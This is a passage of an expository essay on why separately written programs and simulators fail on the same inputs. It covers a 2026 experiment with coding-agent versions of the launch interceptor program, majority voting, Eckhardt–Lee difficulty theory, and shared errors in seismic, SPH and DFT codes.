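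The observed number is 3.7 times the expected one, compared with ten times in 1986, but one very bad version distorts the comparison. It failed 10,469 times, so chance alone would make it coincide with other versions on about 85 inputs, which is most of the 115 expected. The lower ratio therefore may not mean that the agents' failures were less dependent. The excess is much clearer within each language. Chance predicts coincident failures on 24 inputs for the Python versions, 5 for the Rust versions and 3 for the Pascal versions, while the observed number was 419 in all three languages. Shape of Code's reanalysis gave slightly different counts, between 424 and 426, which lead to the same conclusion.

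### The wrong circle

The number 419 recurs because many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. Three of the fifteen launch conditions require the program to test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. One condition uses consecutive points, and the other two use points separated by others in the sequence. The program should find the smallest circle that encloses all three points. In the two conditions with separated points, many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

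The smallest circle that encloses three points is the same as their circumcircle, which passes through all three, only if the points form a triangle with no angle larger than 90 degrees. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are almost in a line, so their circumcircle is large, with a radius of 13. But a circle of radius 5 centred halfway between the first two encloses all three. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

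A mistake like this can easily go unnoticed. One part of each condition is true if at least one set of three points in the whole radar track is too spread out to fit. With dozens of points, another set will often make that part true anyway, so the error doesn't change the result. The mistake had about a 92 percent chance of going undetected in the 200 acceptance tests, which were also likely to miss the students' shared faults.

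The totals that Ron and colleagues published fit together exactly if eighteen of the 48 versions (eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python) fail on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen would then fail on nothing else. The other two would have additional failures of their own, and one of them is the version with 10,469 failures.

Changing the programming language was unlikely to remove this fault, because the error is in the method, not in how the agent codes it. The formula for the circumcircle gives the same wrong answer in Rust as in Pascal. Similarly, if two teams build simulators with a friction law that doesn't hold for wet floors, both simulators will be wrong about wet floors, even if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

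Changing the vendor might have helped more, since different companies train their models separately. Derek Jones, who writes *Shape of Code*, argued in a mailing-list post, *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), that using different language models and programming languages reduces the number of common faults, and he suggested combining Chinese and American models. The experiment gives this only limited support. Among pairs of versions that both failed at least once, 65 percent of those from the same harness failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those from different harnesses. Harnesses don't correspond exactly to companies, because OpenCode ran models from both Qwen and Google, and Google's own harness is counted separately. But the experiment shows that models from different companies can make almost perfectly correlated errors on a task they nearly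 always get right.

The eleven Codex versions that entered the experiment were an exception, as none of them failed on any input. If failure-free versions were distributed at random among the harnesses, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand. OpenAI's models may have learned the right method. Checking any other program against one of these eleven would have exposed all its failures, but an engineer could not have known beforehand which vendor to choose. Each combination of model and language produced only one program, so it is unclear how often the same model would repeat the mistake.

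Ron and colleagues suggest that the models' shared training data could contribute to such coincidences. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, an explanation that fits a fault in two conditions about angles better than it fits the circle fault. For the angle conditions, the specification allows a program to compare either the angle itself or the rest of the full turn. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but, as with the cosine fault in 1986, rounding in the comparison function can change the result in a very close case. The circle conditions seem clear enough. They concern whether the points fit inside a circle, and that circle does not have to pass through all of them.

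### What voting removed and what it left

Despite the shared fault, Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single version to 130.99 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed.

Most of this apparent threefold improvement comes from outvoting one program. The worst of the 48 versions accounts for 10,469 of the 18,597 total failures, or 56 percent. It almost always failed alone, so any two sound versions could outvote it.

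Almost everything that remains after voting comes from the circle fault. A group of three reaches the wrong majority on the 419 shared inputs if at least two of its members are among the eighteen versions with that fault. There are 153 ways to choose two of the eighteen, each of which can be combined with any of the other 30 versions, and 816 ways to choose all three from the eighteen:

153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 groups.

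If each of these groups fails 419 times and no other group fails at all, the average over all the groups is

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96.

The published average is 130.99. Two further versions sharing ten other failures would account for the missing 0.03 and would also give exactly the published number of groups that never failed. No group failed more than 419 times.

Voting thus removed nearly all the failures unique to one version but did little about the shared one. Eighteen of the 48 versions contain the circle fault, so an engineer who chose one version at random would have had a 38 percent chance of getting it. If the engineer had chosen three, the chance that the majority contained the fault would have been 31 percent.

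Voting helps much less without the worst version. It then cuts failures by a factor of only 1.4, from about 173 for the average single version to about 123 for the average group of three. Littlewood and colleagues found a similar drop when they removed the worst student program from the 1986 data, but voting still helped by a factor of 11.

For an engineer using one program to check another, the conditional rate is more informative. When one of the agents' programs fails on an input, another version chosen at random also fails on it about 1 time in 7, compared with about 1 time in 54 in 1986. The agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, but their programs were less effective as checks on one another, exposing about 85 percent of failures instead of 98 percent. Leaving out the worst version, which often failed alone, raises the agents' conditional rate to nearly 1 in 3.

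A vote among all 48 versions would never have gone wrong, because 30 of them were right even on the 419 shared inputs. Voting works only when fewer than half of the versions share a mistake, and it doesn't help an engineer who has just two simulators.

### Several versions or one good one?

Les Hatton, who had earlier compared commercial programs for processing seismic data, argued in 1997 that paying for several versions of a program and taking a majority vote would often be better value than spending the extra money on improving one version. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise his argument, Hatton accepted that the versions' failures are dependent, but judged that a majority vote of three ordinary versions improves reliability over a single ordinary version by more than a state-of-the-art program does. He also expected the gain from voting to grow as the versions improved, though more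 slowly than if they failed independently, so that N-version programming would become better value as the reliability target rose.

A simple calculation by Bishop shows how that could happen. Let p be the probability that a version has no faults, and assume the worst, namely that any two faulty versions will defeat the vote. The vote is then safe only if at least two of the three versions have no faults, which has a probability of

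p²(3 − 2p).

If p is 0.5, the result is also 0.5, so three versions are no safer than one. If p is 0.9, the result is about 0.97, and the risk is roughly three times smaller. At 0.99, it is more than thirty times smaller. On these assumptions, voting helps most when the versions are already good. But the calculation treats faults in different versions as independent. It also uses the same p for a single program as for each of the three, although a developer who wrote only one could spend the money saved on testing it.

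Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the gain from voting generally grows as versions improve, and tested the idea on two sets of data. In one, from Knight and Leveson, they imitated a worse development process by removing the best programs. As the average failure rate rose from 0.0009 to about 0.002, the gain from voting fell from 15 to 8, as Hatton would predict. But it rose again to nearly 16 when only the very worst programs were left.

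The NASA data showed the opposite pattern. Voting gave its largest gains, 64 and 12, in the two situations where single versions failed most often, and gains of less than five where they were more reliable. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the six situations differ in how hard the task is, while Hatton was concerned with better and worse programs for the same task. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that neither experiment was designed to settle the question. They also cited a simulation study in which failures became more dependent as programs became more reliable, but their own preliminary modelling suggested that dependence could rise or fall. They concluded that nobody could assume several versions would be better value without measuring the dependence between them.

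The later experiments support their caution. In van der Meulen's pools, the gain from a second program stopped growing once the programs were fairly reliable. Removing the worst of the agents' programs cut the gain from voting by more than half. Neither experiment showed the steadily increasing benefit from better programs that Hatton expected.

Coding agents lower the costs on both sides of Hatton's comparison. Writing two more versions now costs little, but so does using extra versions to improve a single program. An engineer could run all 48 on the same inputs and investigate whenever they disagree. The circle fault would split the versions 18 to 30 on each of the 419 inputs, and anyone who worked out one such case by hand could find and correct the mistake. There is some evidence that this works. Bishop describes a project with three versions of a nuclear reactor protection program, in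 which comparing their outputs revealed 31 of 33 distinct faults. The researchers found the other two, one of them doubtful, only when they compared the corrected programs with an earlier set. That comparison also exposed a fault shared by all the earlier programs, which had passed an incorrect acceptance test.

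## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

The programmers in these experiments worked separately, yet their programs failed together far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before Knight and Leveson's full paper, showed that if some inputs are harder to handle than others, such excess joint failures will occur on average even when the programmers never communicate.

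### Some inputs are harder than others

A program with a fault fails on the same inputs every time, so chance affects only which input the program receives and which program the team writes. The same team, given the same specification, could easily have made different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that might have been written for the task.

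The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. If θ(x) = 0.1, a program drawn at random has a one in ten chance of failing on x. Suppose that two teams write versions A and B with no contact. Neither team's mistakes affect the other's, so for any single input

P(A and B both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

The product rule holds for each input taken alone. But an engineer needs to know how often both versions fail over all the inputs they receive. Let E stand for an average over those inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. A single version then fails with probability E[θ], and both versions fail together with probability E[θ²]. The product rule gives (E[θ])² instead, which is usually smaller. The gap between them is the variance of θ, the average squared distance of θ from its mean:

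Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − 2(E[θ])² + (E[θ])² = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result for two versions:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if θ is the same for every input that occurs. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes coincident failures more common than the product rule predicts.

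Eckhardt and Lee compared shared failures to tossing two coins together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under the first condition and 0.6 under the second. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so the product rule gives 0.25 for two tails. The actual probability is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26. It is higher because the same condition applies to both coins on each toss, even though neither coin affects the other.

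Littlewood (1996) pointed out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that much of the confusion over N-version programming came from using "independent" for different things. Builders of these systems used to write that independent development produced independent versions, which would fail independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams work independently and their versions fail independently on any given input, but not on an input that nobody knows in advance.

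Dividing the result by E[θ] gives the probability that matters when one version checks another:

P(B fails | A fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

Littlewood explained the extra term using the example of two emergency cooling pumps of the same design. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, if version A fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so version B is more likely than usual to fail on it.

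### A worked example

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.0001. A single version fails with probability

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.001099,

or on about 0.11 percent of inputs. Two versions fail together with probability

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² = 0.00010001,

or on about 0.01 percent of inputs. The product rule gives 0.001099², which is about 0.0000012, so coincident failures are some 83 times as common as it predicts.

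Only 1 percent of inputs are hard, but they cause 91 percent of version A's failures. Version B fails on one in ten hard inputs, so when A fails, B also fails about 9 percent of the time. An engineer who uses B to check A would still catch ten of every eleven failures, but one who multiplied the failure rates would expect B to miss only one in 900.

If better tools remove every failure on the easy inputs, each version becomes slightly more reliable, failing on 0.10 percent of inputs instead of 0.11, but B now misses 10 percent of A's failures instead of 9. If the hard inputs then become ten times rarer, each version becomes ten times more reliable, but B still misses 10 percent of A's failures. The second version becomes a better check only if programmers become less likely to make mistakes on the hard inputs. This could explain why the gain from a second program levelled off at about 100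 in van der Meulen's pools. If about one programmer in a hundred made each of the remaining mistakes, a second program would miss about one failure in a hundred, however few inputs those mistakes affected.

B's failure rate after A has failed is an average of θ over A's failures, so it can't exceed the highest value of θ. That limit is 0.1 in the worked example. It was higher for the coding agents' programs, because θ was about 0.38 on the inputs that exposed the circle fault.

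The students' programs allow a rough estimate of how much the difficulty θ must vary between inputs to produce Knight and Leveson's result. The average failure rate was 0.0007, and when one program failed on an input, a second failed on it about 1 time in 54. If the 27 programs are a fair sample of the programs students might have written, the standard deviation of θ was about 0.0035, five times its mean. That is plausible for a task in which all the programs handled nearly every input correctly.

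Low failure rates don't make failures more independent, because independence requires every input to be equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with versions that fail on only 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99 percent of the inputs cause no failures in any version, and none has a difficulty above 0.1. If the product rule held, a majority vote would need five versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but with this variation in difficulty it needs seventeen.

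Adding versions can make a vote worse. If θ = 0.6 on some input, a single version fails on it 60 percent of the time, and a majority of three fails 65 percent of the time. With enough versions, the vote is almost certain to be wrong on that input. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely, but had no data to estimate θ.

The result is also an average over all the pairs of versions that might have been written. A particular pair may share no failures, as happened with versions 22 and 29 in the Hong Kong experiment. Eckhardt and Lee noted that such a pair doesn't contradict the theory, just as two heads in two tosses don't prove that a coin is biased. But an engineer usually has only two or three versions, far too few to measure θ, so it is easier to use the model to explain coincident failures than to predict them.

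### When the teams use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same pool. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller considered what happens if a manager makes the teams work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function. For any single input, the probability that both versions fail is θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

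P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term is the covariance, the average of (θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB]). Multiplying this out gives E[θAθB] − E[θA]E[θB], which is the true probability that both versions fail minus the probability given by the product rule. The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for one method tend to be harder than average for the other. If those inputs tend to be easier than average for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. With a single method, θA and θB are the same, and the covariance becomes Eckhardt and Lee's variance.

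Suppose each method has the same overall difficulty as in the worked example, with 1 percent of inputs hard and the rest easy, and only the overlap between the methods' hard inputs changes.

| A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Coincident failures per million inputs | B fails, given that A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 108 |
| 1 in 100 (chance overlap) | 1.2 | 1 in 910 |
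| None | 0.2 | 1 in 5,200 |

In the third row, failures are independent because B's hard inputs are no more common among A's hard inputs than among other inputs. If only a tenth of the hard inputs are shared, the two versions fail together more than eight times as often as the product rule predicts, but the second version is still ten times better as a check than one written by the same method.

Inputs that are hard for one method can be easy for another that doesn't need the same special case. In the students' task, some programmers tested whether three points were in a line by measuring an angle, and forgot that it could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Calculating the area of the triangle between the points avoids this mistake, because the area is zero in both cases. But the area method has different hard inputs. For example, if three points are very close together but not in a line, a carelessly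 written program may treat their tiny area as zero.

Bishop describes a case of negatively correlated failures from the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple protection program for a nuclear reactor. In a later study, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused coincident failures. Some pairs did so far more often than the product rule predicts, and others far less. In the pairs with strong negative correlation, one program's wrong output was always 1 and the other's was always 0. These programs never failed together because the first could fail only when the right answer was 0, and the second only when it was 1.

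Littlewood and Miller's result is the best theoretical argument for checking a plan in a different kind of simulator. Two teams that build simulators with the same approximations are like two programmers from the same pool, so Eckhardt and Lee's pessimistic result applies. Different plans could be difficult for a simulator based on other approximations. For example, some simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, while others let them overlap slightly and push them apart with stiff springs. A rigid table on a rigid floor is difficult for the first kind, because many ways of sharing the weight among four legs satisfy the equations. Springs determine how the legs share the weight, but a simulator that uses them can become unstable in a hard collision if its time steps are too long.

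Different approximations don't guarantee different hard cases, though, since both simulators could use the same wrong motor limits. Similarly, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, expected positively correlated failures in reactor protection systems where one program monitors temperature and another monitors pressure, even though they considered this a good way to make two teams think differently. For instance, a sudden accident that changes both readings faster than either team anticipated could be hard for both programs.

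Using different methods does have one guaranteed benefit. The square of θA − θB can't be negative, so its average can't be either, and therefore

E[θAθB] ≤ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])/2.

The two programs in a mixed pair thus fail together no more often than the average for a pair written by method A and a pair written by method B. Littlewood states this advantage with the condition "all other things being equal", which matters because a mixed pair can be less reliable than two versions written by method A if method B is much worse.

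### What makes an input hard

The equations hold regardless of why many programmers mishandle the same input. One reason is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly. Littlewood gives the example of a flight control program, which has to do something much more complicated when landing in severe wind shear than when flying straight and level in perfect weather.

Brilliant and colleagues took the equivalent logical errors in the students' programs as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Programs with seemingly unrelated errors could also fail on the same input if that input was a special case.

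Separately written programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Suppose a radar track contains three points in a line. One programmer might overlook the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees. Another might use a formula for the circle through all three points, which would divide by zero because no such circle exists. Both programs could fail whenever a track contained such points, even though the faulty passages would look unrelated.

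Finding different faults in two versions is therefore weak evidence that they will fail on different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) notes that even people who know a fault in detail can seldom tell how much it affects reliability. A manager could remove most of the faults that two versions share and gain almost nothing, if those faults hardly ever caused a failure.

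The structure of the task can also make failures coincide. Suppose that a program's output is true if at least one of many conditions is true. An error in one condition changes the output only if all the others are false. Let P0 be the probability of that, and suppose that versions A and B make internal errors with probabilities a and b, independently of each other and of the other conditions. The errors become visible with probabilities aP0 and bP0. The product rule then predicts that both versions fail with probability abP0². But the same inputs expose the errors in both versions, so the true probability is abP0, which is larger by a factor of

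abP0 / (aP0 × bP0) = 1/P0.

If all the other conditions are false on only one input in a hundred, and errors in both versions are hidden on the rest, coincident failures are a hundred times as common as the product rule predicts, even though the internal errors are independent. Bishop calls this error masking. He estimated that it could increase coincident failures in the launch interceptor problem by a factor of ten to a hundred. The excess that Knight and Leveson observed falls within that range, but some of their programmers also made the same mistakes, so masking was probably not the only cause.

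Programmers can also share blind spots because they attended similar schools or used the same textbooks. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that this doesn't violate the assumption that the teams work independently. Shared training raises θ on the inputs that the training covers badly, and each team then makes its own mistakes on those inputs. Keeping the teams apart doesn't prevent this. If most textbooks give a method that fails for flat triangles, programmers on different continents will tend to get flat triangles wrong. A manager would do better to choose a team with a different background, although students from two universities evidently weren't different enough to avoid common faults.

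A flawed specification has a similar effect and is harder to detect. In the KFK experiment, three teams each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. Bishop reports that the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Design and coding mistakes tended to be found earlier. In the Project on Diverse Software, which had experienced programmers and good quality control, every fault revealed by comparing the finished programs came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements.

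Teams don't always make the same mistake when a specification is ambiguous. In that project, five of the faults occurred in only one version and two occurred in two versions, because the programmers had interpreted the text differently. A specification that is clear but wrong is worse, because every team that follows it will fail on the affected inputs. For those inputs θ is 1 or close to it, and comparing the versions won't reveal the error.

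Bishop is unsure whether giving each team its own specification would help, since the specifications might describe different tasks, and then two versions could disagree even when both are correct. The experiments he reviewed had more success with relatively formal notation, which left fewer gaps and ambiguities for programmers to resolve.

Testing can also leave the same faults in separate versions if testers overlook the same special cases as programmers. According to Knight's 1987 report, a test input that is only close to the inputs that trigger a failure doesn't reveal the fault.

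Testing both versions with the same set of tests makes shared failures more likely. Suppose both versions contain the same fault, and a set of tests has a 90 percent chance of exposing it. If both teams use the same set, the fault has a 10 percent chance of surviving in both versions. If they use separate sets, each with an independent 90 percent chance of exposing the fault, that chance falls to 1 percent. But sharing tests saves money that a manager could spend on more thorough ones, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

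### Teams that aren't fully isolated

Teams rarely work in complete isolation. They receive the same corrections to the specification and often the same answers to their questions. Some engineers consider strict isolation essential for diversity. Others agree but think isolation harms communication too much. Salako and Strigini report that the Boeing 777's designers gave this reason for not using diverse application software. Salako and Strigini argue that some contact between teams may make the pair of programs more reliable, so designers don't have to choose between total isolation and no diversity.

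Contact changes the first step of Eckhardt and Lee's argument. If both teams depend on the same uncertain event, their failures are no longer independent even on a single input. For each possible outcome c of that event, let θA(x, c) and θB(x, c) be the probabilities that the two versions fail on x. Once c is fixed, the teams make their mistakes separately, so the probabilities multiply. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives

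P(both fail on x) = θA(x)θB(x) + Cov(θA(x, c), θB(x, c)),

where θA(x) and θB(x) are the averages over c, and the covariance is also over c.

Suppose that the specification is ambiguous about an input, and that each team, left alone, has a 20 percent chance of misreading it. Both then fail on the input 4 percent of the time. Now suppose that a coordinator sends both teams an explanation. If it is right, each team's chance of failing drops to 2 percent, but if it is wrong, both teams certainly fail. With a coordinator who is wrong 2 percent of the time, both fail with probability

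0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.02.

The explanation halves the probability that both versions fail, but it also makes one version a worse check on the other. When A fails on this input, B now fails about 51 percent of the time instead of 20, because A's failure probably means that the explanation was wrong. An engineer who looked only at this conditional rate would wrongly conclude that the explanation had done harm. But if the coordinator is wrong more than about 4 percent of the time, the teams would be better off without the explanation.

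Deliberate coordination can also make the covariance negative. Suppose a task has two algorithms, and programs using the first fail on a certain input 20 percent of the time, while programs using the second never do. If each team picks an algorithm by tossing a coin, both choose the first a quarter of the time, so both versions fail with probability 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. If the manager instead requires the teams to use different algorithms, each version considered alone is as likely to fail as before, but they can't both fail on that input because one of them uses the second algorithm.

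Complete isolation is therefore not always the best way to make versions fail on different inputs. A team that knows nothing about an existing simulator may well choose the same approximations because they are standard. If the team knew which approximations that simulator uses, it could deliberately avoid them.

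## Do separately built scientific simulators share errors?

Knight and Leveson's students all wrote programs to the same precise specification. Simulator builders have a less precise goal, which is to make the simulator behave like some part of the world, and they choose which equations to use. Two teams can therefore differ more than the students could, but they also have more ways to make the same mistake, such as choosing the same inaccurate equation.

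### How a simulator differs from a program version

The launch interceptor specification defined the correct output for every input, so a program that followed it was correct by definition. No document defines the correct outputs for a simulator, because engineers judge a simulator by whether it matches the world. Its builders can program their equations without fault and still get wrong answers, as happened with the quadruped's backflip.

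Engineers check a simulator in two ways. Verification tests whether the code solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether the equations describe the world well enough. A second program that solves the same equations can help with verification, but validation needs measurements of the world. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction for programs that calculate the properties of materials. There, verification means testing how well a program reproduces the ideal results of its theory, and validation means comparing those results with experiments.

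A simulator is also rarely exactly right. It might put a robot's speed 1 percent too high or 20 percent too high, and the engineer has to decide how much is too much. Let y be the true speed. Suppose that simulators A and B have an error c in common, and that each also has an error of its own, a or b:

A = y + c + a

B = y + c + b

The difference between them is a − b. The shared error cancels, so comparing the simulators doesn't reveal it, however large it is.

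If B uses better equations without the shared error, the difference becomes c + a − b, so a large c will show up. The students couldn't do this because they all had to follow the same specification. This is the main reason to expect more from a higher-fidelity simulator than from another version of the same program.

Engineers can lose this advantage by fitting the fast model to the higher-fidelity simulator's output, which they often do because simulated data are cheaper than measurements. Suppose a robot's foot sliding on a real floor meets 50 newtons of friction, while the higher-fidelity simulator gives 60 and the fast model gives 45. An engineer who trusts the higher-fidelity simulator adjusts the fast model until it gives 59. The simulators now differ by only 1 newton, but both give the robot at least 9 newtons too much grip. Before the adjustment, a controller could gain nothing in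 the fast model by relying on this extra grip. Now the optimizer may find a controller that relies on it, and that controller will probably pass in the higher-fidelity simulator too.

If the higher-fidelity simulator is right about most things, fitting the fast model to it removes more errors than it adds, so fewer bad controllers reach the second check. But the second simulator will pass a larger share of the bad controllers that do reach it, so the conditional false-acceptance rate s goes up.

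### Nine programs for the same seismic data

Even when teams start from identical equations, their code can contain faults. Les Hatton, who later argued for voting among several versions, measured this effect with Andy Roberts in an experiment between 1990 and 1994, using programs that help companies find oil by processing echoes from layers of rock. The raw recordings contain at least as much noise as signal, so a program cleans them up in about 30 mathematical steps, each working on the output of the one before. Some of the steps solve equations for the motion of waves, but the programs don't simulate the ground as a robot simulator simulates a floor. They suited the experiment because competing companies had written them in secret from the same published mathematics.

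*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how nine of these packages processed the same data. Each had about 750,000 lines of code, of which the experiment probably used about 150,000. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting, so the packages should have produced the same results. Hatton and Roberts compared the results after each of the 14 main steps.

| Point in the processing | Typical spread among the packages |
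|---|---|
| Data read from tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison | about 8% |
| Sixth to tenth comparisons | about 30% to 100% |
| After a step that compresses the data | about 20% |
| Output that a geoscientist inspects | about 100% |

The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start but only one by the end. Geologists rely on two or three for some of their conclusions, and Hatton warned that an error of this size could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. Differences between computers explain little of the disagreement, since a single package's results agreed to four figures on different machines.

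In their 1994 paper, whose abstract appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), Hatton and Roberts reported that disagreement grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code. An average step took about 5,000 lines, so it added a little over 1 percent. Disagreement grew unevenly, and most in the steps that involved the most calculation.

The abstract also calls the disagreement "nonrandom" and describes this as even worse than its size. The differences between packages followed features of the data, whereas rounding or other haphazard errors alone would have scattered them evenly. Some parts of a recording were evidently harder to process than others, much as some inputs are harder in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps, so no single bad package was responsible.

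Hatton also observed that the results formed distinct groups, with some outliers. This is the most worrying observation for anyone who uses one package to check another, because the packages were supposed to do the same calculation and at most one group could be close to the right answer. Any two packages in another group agreed with each other and were both wrong. But the groups need not come from shared faults, because the programmers may have followed different conventions on some point that the 46 pages left open.

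The comparison was still a good way to find faults. Several times, Hatton and Roberts reported an obvious discrepancy to a package's developers, and each time the developers found a fault and removed the discrepancy by fixing it. One common mistake was counting from the wrong starting point in a list, which shifted the whole recording by one or two time steps. These shifts would have made the measured disagreement even larger, so Hatton and Roberts corrected for them first.

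But the experiment had no equivalent of Knight and Leveson's gold program, so it could measure only how much the packages differed from one another. It would not have revealed a fault shared by all nine. If two simulators agree to only one significant figure, almost every comparison will show a difference. An engineer using them would have to ignore all but the largest differences, and could miss a serious error. Checking only whether the robot stays up in both simulators is a loose comparison of this kind.

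The packages differed more when the specification was looser, but the differences were also harder to interpret. In 20 further steps, where the companies used their own variants of a method, the disagreement was two to seven times as large as in the main steps.

### A numerical method that stopped gas from mixing

Computers can't solve most equations of physics exactly, so a programmer has to choose an approximate method. Two programs that use the same method can share its errors even if neither contains a programming mistake.

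Astrophysicists have two main methods for simulating gas. A grid code divides space into cells and calculates how much gas flows between neighbouring cells. A smoothed particle hydrodynamics (SPH) code follows many particles, each carrying a fixed mass of gas, and finds the density at any point by averaging over nearby particles.

When two layers of gas slide past each other, small ripples on the boundary grow into vortices that mix the layers. This is the Kelvin-Helmholtz instability. Agertz and colleagues (2007), in *Fundamental differences between SPH and grid methods*, tested whether particle (SPH) and grid codes reproduce it. They set up the gas as particles and then transferred it to a grid, so that all the codes started from nearly the same state. They also tried several particle arrangements, in case a neat lattice favoured the grid codes.

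*Kelvin-Helmholtz instabilities with Godunov SPH* (2009) describes a comparison of two standard SPH codes, GADGET2 and GASOLINE, with five grid codes. In a test with two layers of gas, the grid codes produced vortices even when one layer was much denser than the other, but both SPH codes produced them only when the densities were equal. In a second test, with a dense blob of gas in a fast stream, fingers of gas grew from the front of the blob in the grid codes, while in the SPH codes the stream only compressed the blob.

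An astrophysicist who checked GADGET2's result in GASOLINE would have found agreement and might have concluded that the layers don't mix. Testing both codes beforehand on layers of equal density would have given false confidence, because both handle that case well. In terms of Littlewood and Miller's covariance, a jump in density was a hard input for both SPH codes but not for the grid codes, so comparing an SPH code with a grid code exposed the error.

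This happens because standard SPH averages over nearby particles, which blurs the density at such a jump. The resulting pressure error pushes the layers apart, as if the gas had surface tension. *An improved SPH scheme for cosmological simulations* (2015) demonstrates this with about 1.5 million particles. In the standard scheme, the false surface tension kept the ripples from growing at all. Artificial viscosity, which SPH codes add to handle shock waves, also damped the small movements that should have started the mixing.

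Other researchers soon disputed that the difference between the methods was fundamental. In 2008 Price suggested letting heat pass artificially between neighbouring particles, which smooths the jump at the boundary. The 2015 scheme includes such a term, and it nearly eliminated the false surface tension and allowed the layers to mix.

It was less clear how closely the corrected codes matched the true solution. Researchers normally test this by increasing the resolution until the result stops changing. But if the boundary between the layers is perfectly sharp, a finer simulation keeps producing finer ripples and the result never settles. *The Kelvin-Helmholtz instability and smoothed particle hydrodynamics* (2019) therefore used a smooth boundary, for which a settled answer exists, to study how SPH approaches that answer.

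The same paper notes that grid codes have errors too. They average the gas over each cell, so it loses some of its fine structure whenever it moves between cells. The 2007 disagreement showed that at least one method was wrong, but researchers needed to explain the false surface tension to know which. Similarly, an engineer whose simulators disagree about a controller needs to explain the disagreement to know which is wrong, and shouldn't assume that the slower one is right.

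### Forty ways of solving the same equations

Materials scientists have measured shared errors more exactly than anyone else. Many of them predict the properties of crystals using density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the equation for many electrons, too complicated to solve directly, with one for their overall density. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the electrons' interaction, so everyone uses an approximate formula, called a functional. A popular one is PBE, named after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof.

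The choice of functional fixes the equations completely, so any remaining differences come from how each code solves them. Some codes calculate every electron. Others save time by treating only the outer electrons in full and representing the effect of the inner ones with a simplified force, called a pseudopotential.

To compare two codes, researchers have each calculate how the energy of a crystal changes as its volume changes. Suppose the codes give energies E1(V) and E2(V), and V0 is the volume at which the crystal settles. The difference for that crystal is

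Δ = √( ∫ (E1(V) − E2(V))² dV / 0.12V0 ),

where the integral runs from 6 percent below V0 to 6 percent above it. It is the typical gap between the two curves, after lining them up at their lowest points. The overall Δ is the average over many elements, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Researchers can calculate a curve from measured properties in the same way, so they can express the gap between a code and an experiment in the same unit.

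*Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions* (Lejaeghere, Van Speybroeck and colleagues, 2012) compares VASP and GPAW with a reference code, WIEN2k, for the crystals of most elements. WIEN2k includes every electron in its calculations, while VASP and GPAW use a faster method.

| Comparison, all with the PBE functional | Average Δ (meV per atom) |
|---|---|
| VASP and WIEN2k | 1.9 |
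| GPAW and WIEN2k | 3.3 |
| VASP and experiment | 23.5 |

VASP was thus about twelve times closer to WIEN2k than to the measured crystals. If the codes had each missed the experimental curves by 23.5 meV in unrelated ways, they would typically have differed from each other by about √2 × 23.5, or 33 meV. They differed by an average of only 1.9 meV, so nearly all of the error must have been common to both. Comparing the codes with each other could not have revealed this shared error, because two nearly perfect codes could also differ by 1.9 meV.

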